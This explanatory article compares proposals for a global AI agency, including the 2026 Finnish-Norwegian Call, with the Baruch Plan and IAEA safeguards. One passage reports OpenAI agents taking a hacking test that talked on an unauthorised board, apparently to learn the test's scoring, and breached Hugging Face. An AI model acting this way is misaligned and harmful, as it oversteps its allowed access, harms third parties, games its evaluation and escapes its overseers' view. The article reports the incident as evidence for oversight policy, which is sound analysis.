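# Precedents for a global AI agency: earlier international safety and science bodies, and how far they fit AI

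## What a global AI agency would be

A global AI agency is a proposed international body with standing powers over advanced artificial intelligence. No such body exists, and its supporters disagree about what powers it should have. Some want an organisation that writes safety standards and leaves enforcement to national regulators. Others want international inspectors who can test a company's models and restrict their release. Nearly all of them cite existing international bodies as precedents. They most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and sometimes the bodies for aviation, finance, climate science or physics.

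Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, now support the idea of a global AI agency. On 21 September 2026 they launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them.

### The Call of September 2026

In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test every model before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions can draw on scientific expertise and trusted testing. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms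 and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. Verification means outsiders checking that a state or company does what it has promised. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help, at which a model triggers extra duties.

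Under the Call's cautious wording, UN members would only explore an institution, and a body that "enables" verification might only agree on methods while national institutes run the tests. Nothing in the text would let the institution stop a company from training or releasing a model. The leaders also did not say where any threshold should be set. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted, the Call is not binding and sets up no agency, so governments would still have to negotiate all of this.

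Press accounts go beyond what the leaders wrote. The same article places the institution "under the UN framework", and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes it as setting binding standards and carrying out checks itself. Støre's comparison of the proposed body to the IAEA, reported by Anews, encouraged that reading, but the signatories have asked for much less than an equivalent of the IAEA.

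The number of signatories grew after the launch, when 22 leaders from 20 countries signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The first countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 28 October, more than 30 states and the Commission had signed, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*. That day, Stubb and Støre held an online meeting attended by leaders from 31 countries, according to a Norwegian government figure in CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu*. Experts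 from interested states are now to discuss what international mechanisms might be possible, Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reported after the meeting.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian text. France has since launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security, on 9 November, with five other countries, Finland and Norway among them, and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not join. The British government wants to use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to assemble what The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI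 technology* (2026) called a "coalition of the willing" on regulation. These groups overlap, but the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have signed neither the Finnish-Norwegian text nor the French one.

### Why the idea came back in 2026

At the G7 summit in France in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told leaders that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, and that the task should not be left to technology companies alone, SecurityWeek reported. An incident at OpenAI then made the subject urgent.

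Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to its August incident report, OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers were probably a swarm of its own AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

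OpenAI identified its own agents four days after the victim had gone public. This delay weakens the case for relying on developers alone to notice and report such incidents. It does not by itself justify an international body, because a competent national regulator with access to OpenAI's logs could also have investigated.

Calls for a slower pace came from inside the industry at about the same time. In late July, employees of several rival AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that would let the world "pace" AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they were not yet asking any company to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work within AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments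 cooperate globally. The Call followed nine days later, and Støre said that concerns from representatives of AI companies had prompted it. But according to the Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX support a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose it.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a narrower international body that would mainly set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they also want developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first. This proposal responds quite directly to the July attack. Such an agency would need far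 less agreement among states than one with authority over all AI development, because it would deal with how companies hold and test certain models and would not have to decide what they may build.

### "An IAEA for AI"

The slogan dates from the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 22 May, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. Above some threshold of capability or of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models), an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely companies deployed a model, and set how tightly they had to secure it. It would leave companies below the threshold alone. They also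 suggested a limit, backed by such an organisation, on how fast frontier capability could grow each year, so the talk of pacing in 2026 revives part of the original proposal.

In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could also serve as models. The three bodies do very different work, so his proposal left open what an AI agency should do. The IAEA carries out inspections, the aviation organisation writes technical standards, and the climate panel reviews scientific evidence and has no regulatory power.

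The demand returned at the UN in September 2025, this time without a proposal for an agency. According to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025), more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts petitioned for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Guterres has moved between the idea of an agency and that of rules without one. He welcomed the Call the day it launched and repeated its passage about an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. Two months later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked member states for a risk management framework within a year, with independent oversight. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes his aim as compatible national approaches,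 with independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Governments could do all of that without founding an agency. The summit ended with a political appeal, and the newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

### Five jobs and several legal forms

Two papers from 2023 clarify what people mean by an international institution for AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues started with functions that might need to be performed internationally and grouped them into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to leading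 AI. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together, with enough compute and access to models, to work on AI safety.

*International AI Institutions* (Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, 2023) reviews published proposals for such institutions and identifies seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, international joint research, and distribution of benefits and access.

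The two schemes overlap heavily. For comparison with earlier bodies, five jobs cover most of the ground.

| Job | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Climate panel |
| Set standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation | Civil aviation; Financial Action Task Force |
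| Verify | Advanced AI Governance Organization (possibly) | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA; chemical weapons inspectors |
| Run joint research | AI Safety Project | International joint research | CERN |
| Restrict or enforce | No separate model | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |

Maas and Villalobos put verification and restriction under one heading. They are better kept apart, because a body can be good at finding out what happened and have no means of stopping it. Sharing access to AI is not one of the five jobs, but it gives states a reason to join. Emergency response is not one of the five either, but it most closely matches the Call's idea of convening states when a model crosses a threshold. Measured against the table, the Finnish-Norwegian institution would set standards and have some part in verification. It would not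 run research, and the signatories gave it no power to impose restrictions.

Any of these jobs can be done through several legal forms. A treaty is a written agreement that binds, under international law, the states that ratify it, and it may or may not create an organisation. A UN specialised agency is an organisation with its own founding treaty, members and budget, which works with the UN under a formal agreement. The aviation organisation is one; the IAEA reports to the UN but is technically not a specialised agency. An informal body is a group of governments or regulators that work together without a treaty and rely on peer pressure, as the Financial Action Task Force does against money laundering. Informal bodies can start within months but cannot legally bind anyone. The Call uses only the word "institution", which leaves all these forms open.

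### Four meanings of "unprecedented"

Sceptics often object that a global AI agency would be unprecedented, and supporters reply that countries created a similar agency for nuclear energy decades ago. Both can be right, because "unprecedented" has at least four meanings here.

The weakest sense in which a global AI agency would be new is its subject. No international agency has had advanced AI as its field, but atomic energy was a new subject for an international agency in the 1950s, and so was the ozone layer in the 1980s. A new subject is therefore little reason to doubt that earlier bodies are useful precedents.

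Whether a global AI agency's powers would be new depends on which powers it had. International inspectors already visit industrial sites, and international bodies already write technical rules that most countries follow. It would be much harder to find a precedent for an international body ordering a private company to stop training a model without going through a government.

In 2023, Altman and his colleagues described a single authority that would inspect, audit, test against standards and restrict deployment. Each of these powers may have a precedent, but the combination would be new. Combining them also has drawbacks, because states that would readily accept a scientific review from an organisation may resist that organisation if it also polices them.

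The last meaning, new conditions, is probably the most important. An agency's powers might be entirely familiar and still work badly because the technology or its owners differ. In remarks at Bridgetown, reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Guterres argued that power used to shift among countries but now moves from states to a small number of companies and people, and that post-war institutions, including the UN, are not equipped for this. If he is right, a successful nuclear inspectorate shows that states can agree to inspection, but does not show whether inspection would work on a software company.

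### Five questions for every case

To judge whether an agency's success could carry over to AI, one has to know its circumstances as well as its powers. Asking the same five questions about each agency reveals those circumstances.

1. What set it off, and how long did it take? Some bodies followed a disaster and others a slow build-up of evidence, and the gap between first proposal and working organisation varies a great deal. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, builds his criticism of the Call on this point: a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, so governments should enforce the laws they already have and make developers liable, cash.ch reported. Guterres wants a framework within a year. The record of earlier bodies is the best available test of which expectation is realistic.

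2. Who held the technology? A government that owns its reactors can open them to inspectors on its own decision. Where private companies own the technology, a state has to pass laws or use licences to bind them. The number of owners matters too, because a handful of large firms is easier to watch than thousands of small ones.

3. What could outsiders observe? Inspectors do best with things that are large, rare or hard to hide. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board inside a test, and what revealed them was the damage at another company. An AI agency would need to see a good deal earlier than that, by examining the models themselves or by tracking the chips and data centres that developers depend on.

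4. Why did states join? Fear of the technology has seldom been the only reason; governments also join for benefits or to avoid exclusion. Both kinds of inducement are on the table for AI. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), and Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about three billion dollars, though Berliner Zeitung notes that the summit declaration names no donors. French President Emmanuel Macron prefers exclusion. He told the same summit that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of access to markets.

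5. What happened on a breach? Non-compliance is a state's breach of its obligations, as found by the body that oversees them, and the response can range from a critical report to trade restrictions or referral to the UN Security Council. Rules on paper are a poor guide here, so the cases that count are those in which a state did break its promises and the others had to decide what to do. The signatories of the September Call have not said what should follow if a company skips its tests or a government lets it.

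## The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. This went well beyond the agency that Altman and his colleagues suggested in 2023, which would let AI companies keep their models.

American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly approved it in January 1946. That month the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. On 16 March, less than eight weeks after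 their first meeting, the consultants finished what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

### Why the consultants preferred ownership

The consultants first looked for a system of inspection, as most people did at the time. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained why they gave that up. Peaceful and military work share most of the same steps, from mine to refinery to reactor, so an inspector would have to judge what the operators intended. Guarding a single plant that separated explosive uranium from ordinary uranium might take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Good scientists would not want such a job, and the consultants thought it might attract the kind of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, because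 they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

Ownership would make the inspectors' task much simpler. If only an international authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, whatever they plan to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". Other states would not have to wait for proof that somebody was building a bomb.

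The scheme depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which occurs in high concentrations in only a few places and had little commercial use in 1946. The consultants conceded that control would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could have been extracted from clay or iron.

Their Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do its own research on atomic explosives so that no state could surprise it. States and companies could operate research reactors, and later some power reactors, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. Inspectors would still search for secret mines. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority might take its evidence to a body such as the International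 Court, which could ask the government to let them in. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no state would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory.

The weakest part of the design was the line between dangerous and safe activities. To leave power reactors in national hands, the consultants relied on "denaturing", or mixing the fuel with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. They admitted that a state could reverse this with a large technical effort. Doubts arose as soon as the report was published, and the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had to convene leading scientists to review how much safety denaturing gave. Denaturing did not work, and without it the Authority would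 probably have had to run most power reactors itself or fall back on the heavy inspection that the consultants had rejected.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the fullest study of the episode's bearing on AI. It reports that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, and swift punishment of any state that broke the rules.

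Baruch addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He said that before a country gave up any "winning weapons", it needed a guarantee of safety and not only words (text kept by the American Institute in Taiwan). His guarantee was that no state could veto a punishment. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could block its decisions, and Baruch wanted to suspend that right in atomic matters. The consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate penalties, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates applauded Baruch's speech but privately told one another that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

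Several Americans thought the clause pointless as well. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, all argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other states would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Their argument was strong, because the only sanction that could frighten the Soviet Union was war, and a change in voting rules would not have made a war easier to fight. But the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in a United Nations where the United States and its allies had a large majority. Baruch was asking it to give up that protection for a change that would have added little to enforcement.

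On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the order of steps in the American one. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. One committee under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would check that states kept the agreement. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians believe the Soviet Union made the offer for propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept.

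On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report built on Baruch's principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. A parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand quotes the report's ban on vetoes, under which no government could obstruct inspection or punishment. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto still applied, and no treaty could bind the Soviet Union without its consent. The talks continued without result. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

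### Who gives up what first

Barnard and colleagues left the order of steps to diplomats. They wrote that the sequence might decide whether states accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked once in place. The United States and the Soviet Union turned out to disagree about the sequence more than about anything else. The reason is easiest to see by following the American plan through its stages and asking what a dishonest government could gain at each one.

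During the talks, the United States would have to reveal some secret theory so that other delegations could understand the proposal. A Soviet government acting in bad faith could take the information and walk out. The American risk at this stage was real but fairly small. Acheson's committee estimated that the information might save a well-equipped rival up to one of the five years it would need to build a bomb.

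After the treaty came into force, the Authority's geologists would survey raw materials, a step that put most of the risk on the Soviet Union. It would have to admit foreigners and show them its deposits, and probably much else. American planners knew so little about the country that they had great difficulty choosing targets there, and some American generals favoured a preventive war, so a survey could have served as a target list. Meanwhile, the United States would still have its bombs and could keep making more. It could also stop the process after the survey, having learned a great deal and given up little, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union could cheat too by hiding a mine, but it would then have to hide a whole industry to use the ore.

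In the next stage the Authority would take over the separation plants and reactors, but the existing ones would still be in Tennessee and Washington State, where the US government could seize them if the scheme broke down. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that a breakdown during the transition would leave the United States "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The US government had published the report, so Soviet diplomats could read this too. The balance would shift only after the Authority had built plants in other countries, including the Soviet Union, which could then seize the plants on its own territory.

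*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to Australia from the talks, quotes Baruch's conditions. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full know-how only after control was in effective operation and punishments were agreed. Because Baruch set a condition rather than a date, an American government that had changed its mind could have gone on finding the controls inadequate. If the United States did keep its word, it would lose its lead for good, and a Soviet government that had secretly hoarded material could then have been ahead.

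Gromyko's proposed sequence shifted nearly all of the early risk to the United States, which would lose its weapons within months, before anyone had established what the Soviet Union was building.

Wallace compared the Soviet position to a card game. Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. A less demanding order was conceivable, since the State Department had drafted a plan in December 1945 under which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. But no sequence removes the underlying problem, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a trade-off between transparency and security. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to strike, so Stalin would not have considered it safe.

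### Bad terms, Stalin's bomb or the American lead

One explanation for the plan's failure is its terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, summarises Boudreaux and colleagues as arguing that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. This fits Soviet objections at the time, such as when *Pravda* asked why the United States should be free to go on making bombs through most of the process. But the terms explain the failure only if better ones could have persuaded Stalin, and there is little sign that they could.

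Stalin had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. The papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either, so his testimony is evidence against both governments. Historians have had far fewer Soviet sources than American ones, so claims about Stalin's motives call for some caution.

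The evidence on the American side is fuller and unflattering. Baruch's team preferred no deal to one with larger concessions, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. Groves, who signed the letter recommending the consultants' plan for consideration, was at the same time secretly working to secure the world's uranium for the United States and its allies. In December 1945 he claimed that their purchasing trust controlled 97% of output. A government that thinks its lead is large and lasting also has little reason to trade it away. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four, which was much closer. American planners also overrated their own arsenal, and a war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country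 had about seven.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have saved the plan. This seems right. Stalin was probably resolved enough to reject any version with real inspection, and the United States was too reluctant to accept any version he might have signed. Baruch's terms explain how the plan failed more than why, because they let Moscow refuse without appearing to defend its own bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet government content with junior status. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome.

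### How far the case fits AI

In 1946 the United States had a lead in atomic weapons that its own experts expected to disappear within five to twenty years. Supporters of the plan argued that the country should trade this lead for a lasting system of control while it was still worth something. Supporters of a global AI agency could make the same case to whichever country is ahead in AI, but they would face the same problem of deciding which steps come first. If an agency began by registering every large data centre, the leading country would learn how far behind its rival was and where the rival's facilities were, while its own companies kept training models. If the leader had to stop training first, the rival could catch up unobserved. A workable sequence would require both sides to disclose things of similar value at each step, which would be easier for rivals of roughly equal strength.

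A larger difference is who owns the technology. In 1946 the US government owned the bombs and the plants, and could have transferred them by treaty and legislation. Private companies build most frontier AI, so an international owner would first have to buy them out, or governments would have to expropriate them. The price would also be far higher, because businesses around the world already use AI, while uranium had hardly any market when the consultants proposed international ownership of it. These are strong reasons to doubt that international ownership of frontier AI is practical, even if the great powers wanted it.

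The reasoning behind the "red light" can apply without international ownership. Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium, and several of the proposals in Hatz's review would control their supply. If governments required a licence for every training run above a certain amount of compute, inspectors who found an unlicensed run would not have to prove what the model was for. The fit is imperfect because a warehouse full of chips may be doing ordinary commercial work, so inspectors would need a way to tell training from other uses.

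*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws the main lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest. The vote complicates this, because ten governments, including the only one with atomic bombs, endorsed an authority with powers of ownership, inspection and punishment that no great power could veto. The shock of Hiroshima, a recent world war and an organised movement of scientists helped governments consider such powers in 1946. International control is still conceivable, and Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea in 2024 for new technologies.

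The ten countries that endorsed the plan, however, gave up little by doing so. Nine had no bombs to surrender, and by the time of the vote the tenth, the United States, was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Signatures on the Call of September 2026 should likewise count for less when the signatory hosts no leading AI developer. In one respect AI diplomacy is less advanced than atomic diplomacy was in 1946, when the country that held the technology at least endorsed the plan.

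No state ever granted the Authority its powers or handed it a mine, a reactor or a bomb. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that for AI, too, partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Nuclear diplomacy slowly moved in that direction. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the war, and that states eventually adopted the tools they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof.

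## The International Atomic Energy Agency

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments kept their own uranium and plants, so an international body could only check what they did with them. The IAEA, based in Vienna, has made those checks since 1957. In 2025 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

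### The bargain

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, in a speech that became known as "Atoms for Peace". Under his plan, governments would contribute uranium and other nuclear material to a common stock, and the agency would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to bargain with. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, finds several motives behind the speech. Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology, slow the spread of weapons, make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, and turn public attention away from the bomb. She adds that several leading figures of the time thought they could not stop the spread of weapons anyway.

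The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in July 1957, less than four years after the speech. It gives the agency a "dual mandate" (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*) to promote nuclear energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Promotion gave states a reason to join, because a country that wanted a reactor could get training and technical help along with the inspectors. The common stock of nuclear material never became significant, since most buyers dealt directly with the supplying countries.

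Early inspections covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and only where a government or its supplier had agreed to them. A country could have one inspected reactor and another secret one without breaking any promise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, closed that gap for members without nuclear weapons, which promise never to acquire them and accept inspections covering all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate on disarmament. Those five do not have to accept inspections, though all have volunteered some civilian sites.

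Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that this treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They see no comparable understanding between the major powers on AI so far. The exemption for the five would be an even bigger problem in an AI treaty on the same terms, because they include the United States and China, and inspectors would mainly visit countries with little frontier AI.

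### How safeguards work

The IAEA's "safeguards" are its system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections for nuclear material. They start with a declaration, in which a government tells the agency how each plant is laid out and what nuclear material it holds. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes one of the main documents, the physical inventory listing. In it, the operator lists the material in each part of a plant by type, amount, form (such as pellets, powder or gas) and exact location, along with any change since the last report.

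The agency then draws up a material balance. It takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with the stock at the end. Inspectors call any difference "material unaccounted for". This figure would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything.

Inspectors cannot weigh everything on every visit. Once they have measured a container, they seal it, and next time they need only check that the seal is intact. Cameras record activity in places such as the ponds where operators keep spent fuel. The seals and cameras give the agency what it calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material has been. If the record has a gap, inspectors have to measure the material again.

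Inspectors compare the operator's books with what is on site, count items, weigh a selection of them and take samples. They also wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal undeclared work. In Vienna, analysts check these findings against trade data that states volunteer and a database, updated twice a day, of news, scientific papers and company announcements. According to Krawec, the system works because these sources overlap, so a false declaration would have to match evidence the government does not control. The agency draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

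The director general reports any problem to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds a state in non-compliance, Article XII.C of the Statute requires it to report the matter to the UN Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Board still has wide discretion over what counts as a reportable breach and how long to wait before reporting it. The IAEA itself cannot punish anyone, but the Council can impose sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and no permanent member uses the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

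### Why counting plutonium was never enough

The agency defines its task in terms of "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235).

Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel. If the operator of such a plant could measure the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. The plant could easily show 50 kg unaccounted for when none had been stolen, and it could show nothing missing after somebody had stolen enough for several bombs.

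Inspectors could prove a theft from the accounts alone only if the loss were even larger. If 80 kg is the standard deviation of the annual balance, and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing a theft and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the smallest loss they can reliably detect is about 3.3 times 80 kg, or 260 kg. That is more than 30 significant quantities.

Balancing the books every month reduces the uncertainty of each balance to about 7 kg, just under one significant quantity. This helps detect a sudden theft but is much less help with a slow one, because an instrument that always reads 1% too low will still be wrong by 80 kg at the end of the year. The agency therefore also uses seals, cameras and frequent visits at such plants to check that nothing has left the building by an unmonitored route, and more accurate scales would not have removed the need for inspectors on site.

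### Iraq and North Korea

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, call the agency’s safeguards work extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the regular inspectors did not visit. The accounts for the declared material had not revealed the programme, because it relied mostly on material and plants that Iraq never declared.

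In response, the agency began to look for undeclared activity as well. The reform took six years, even though Iraq had made the old system's flaws clear. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state can sign on top of its existing one. A state with a protocol must declare far more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit other locations, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. About 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, and the states that cause most concern have the least reason to sign.

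North Korea is a different sort of failure, because the inspectors did detect the breach. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples from its laboratory showed that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and in April 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council.

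The Council asked North Korea to reconsider. The United States then negotiated directly, and in 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA inspection in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a separate uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The freeze had delayed North Korea's plutonium programme by about eight years, but it depended on a deal between two governments, and the IAEA could not keep it going.

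### Iran

In 2002, exiled Iranian opposition figures revealed an enrichment plant that Iran had built in secret. Inspectors confirmed the violations, and in 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council told Iran to stop certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Those sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted extensive inspections and strict limits, including a 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment. That level is enough for power reactors but far below weapons grade, which is roughly 90%.

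The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, reports that the Trump administration thought the deal gave Iran too much and required too little inspection. The deal weakened once the United States reimposed sanctions, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. Inspectors did their job in the deal's early years but had no influence over whether the United States stayed in it.

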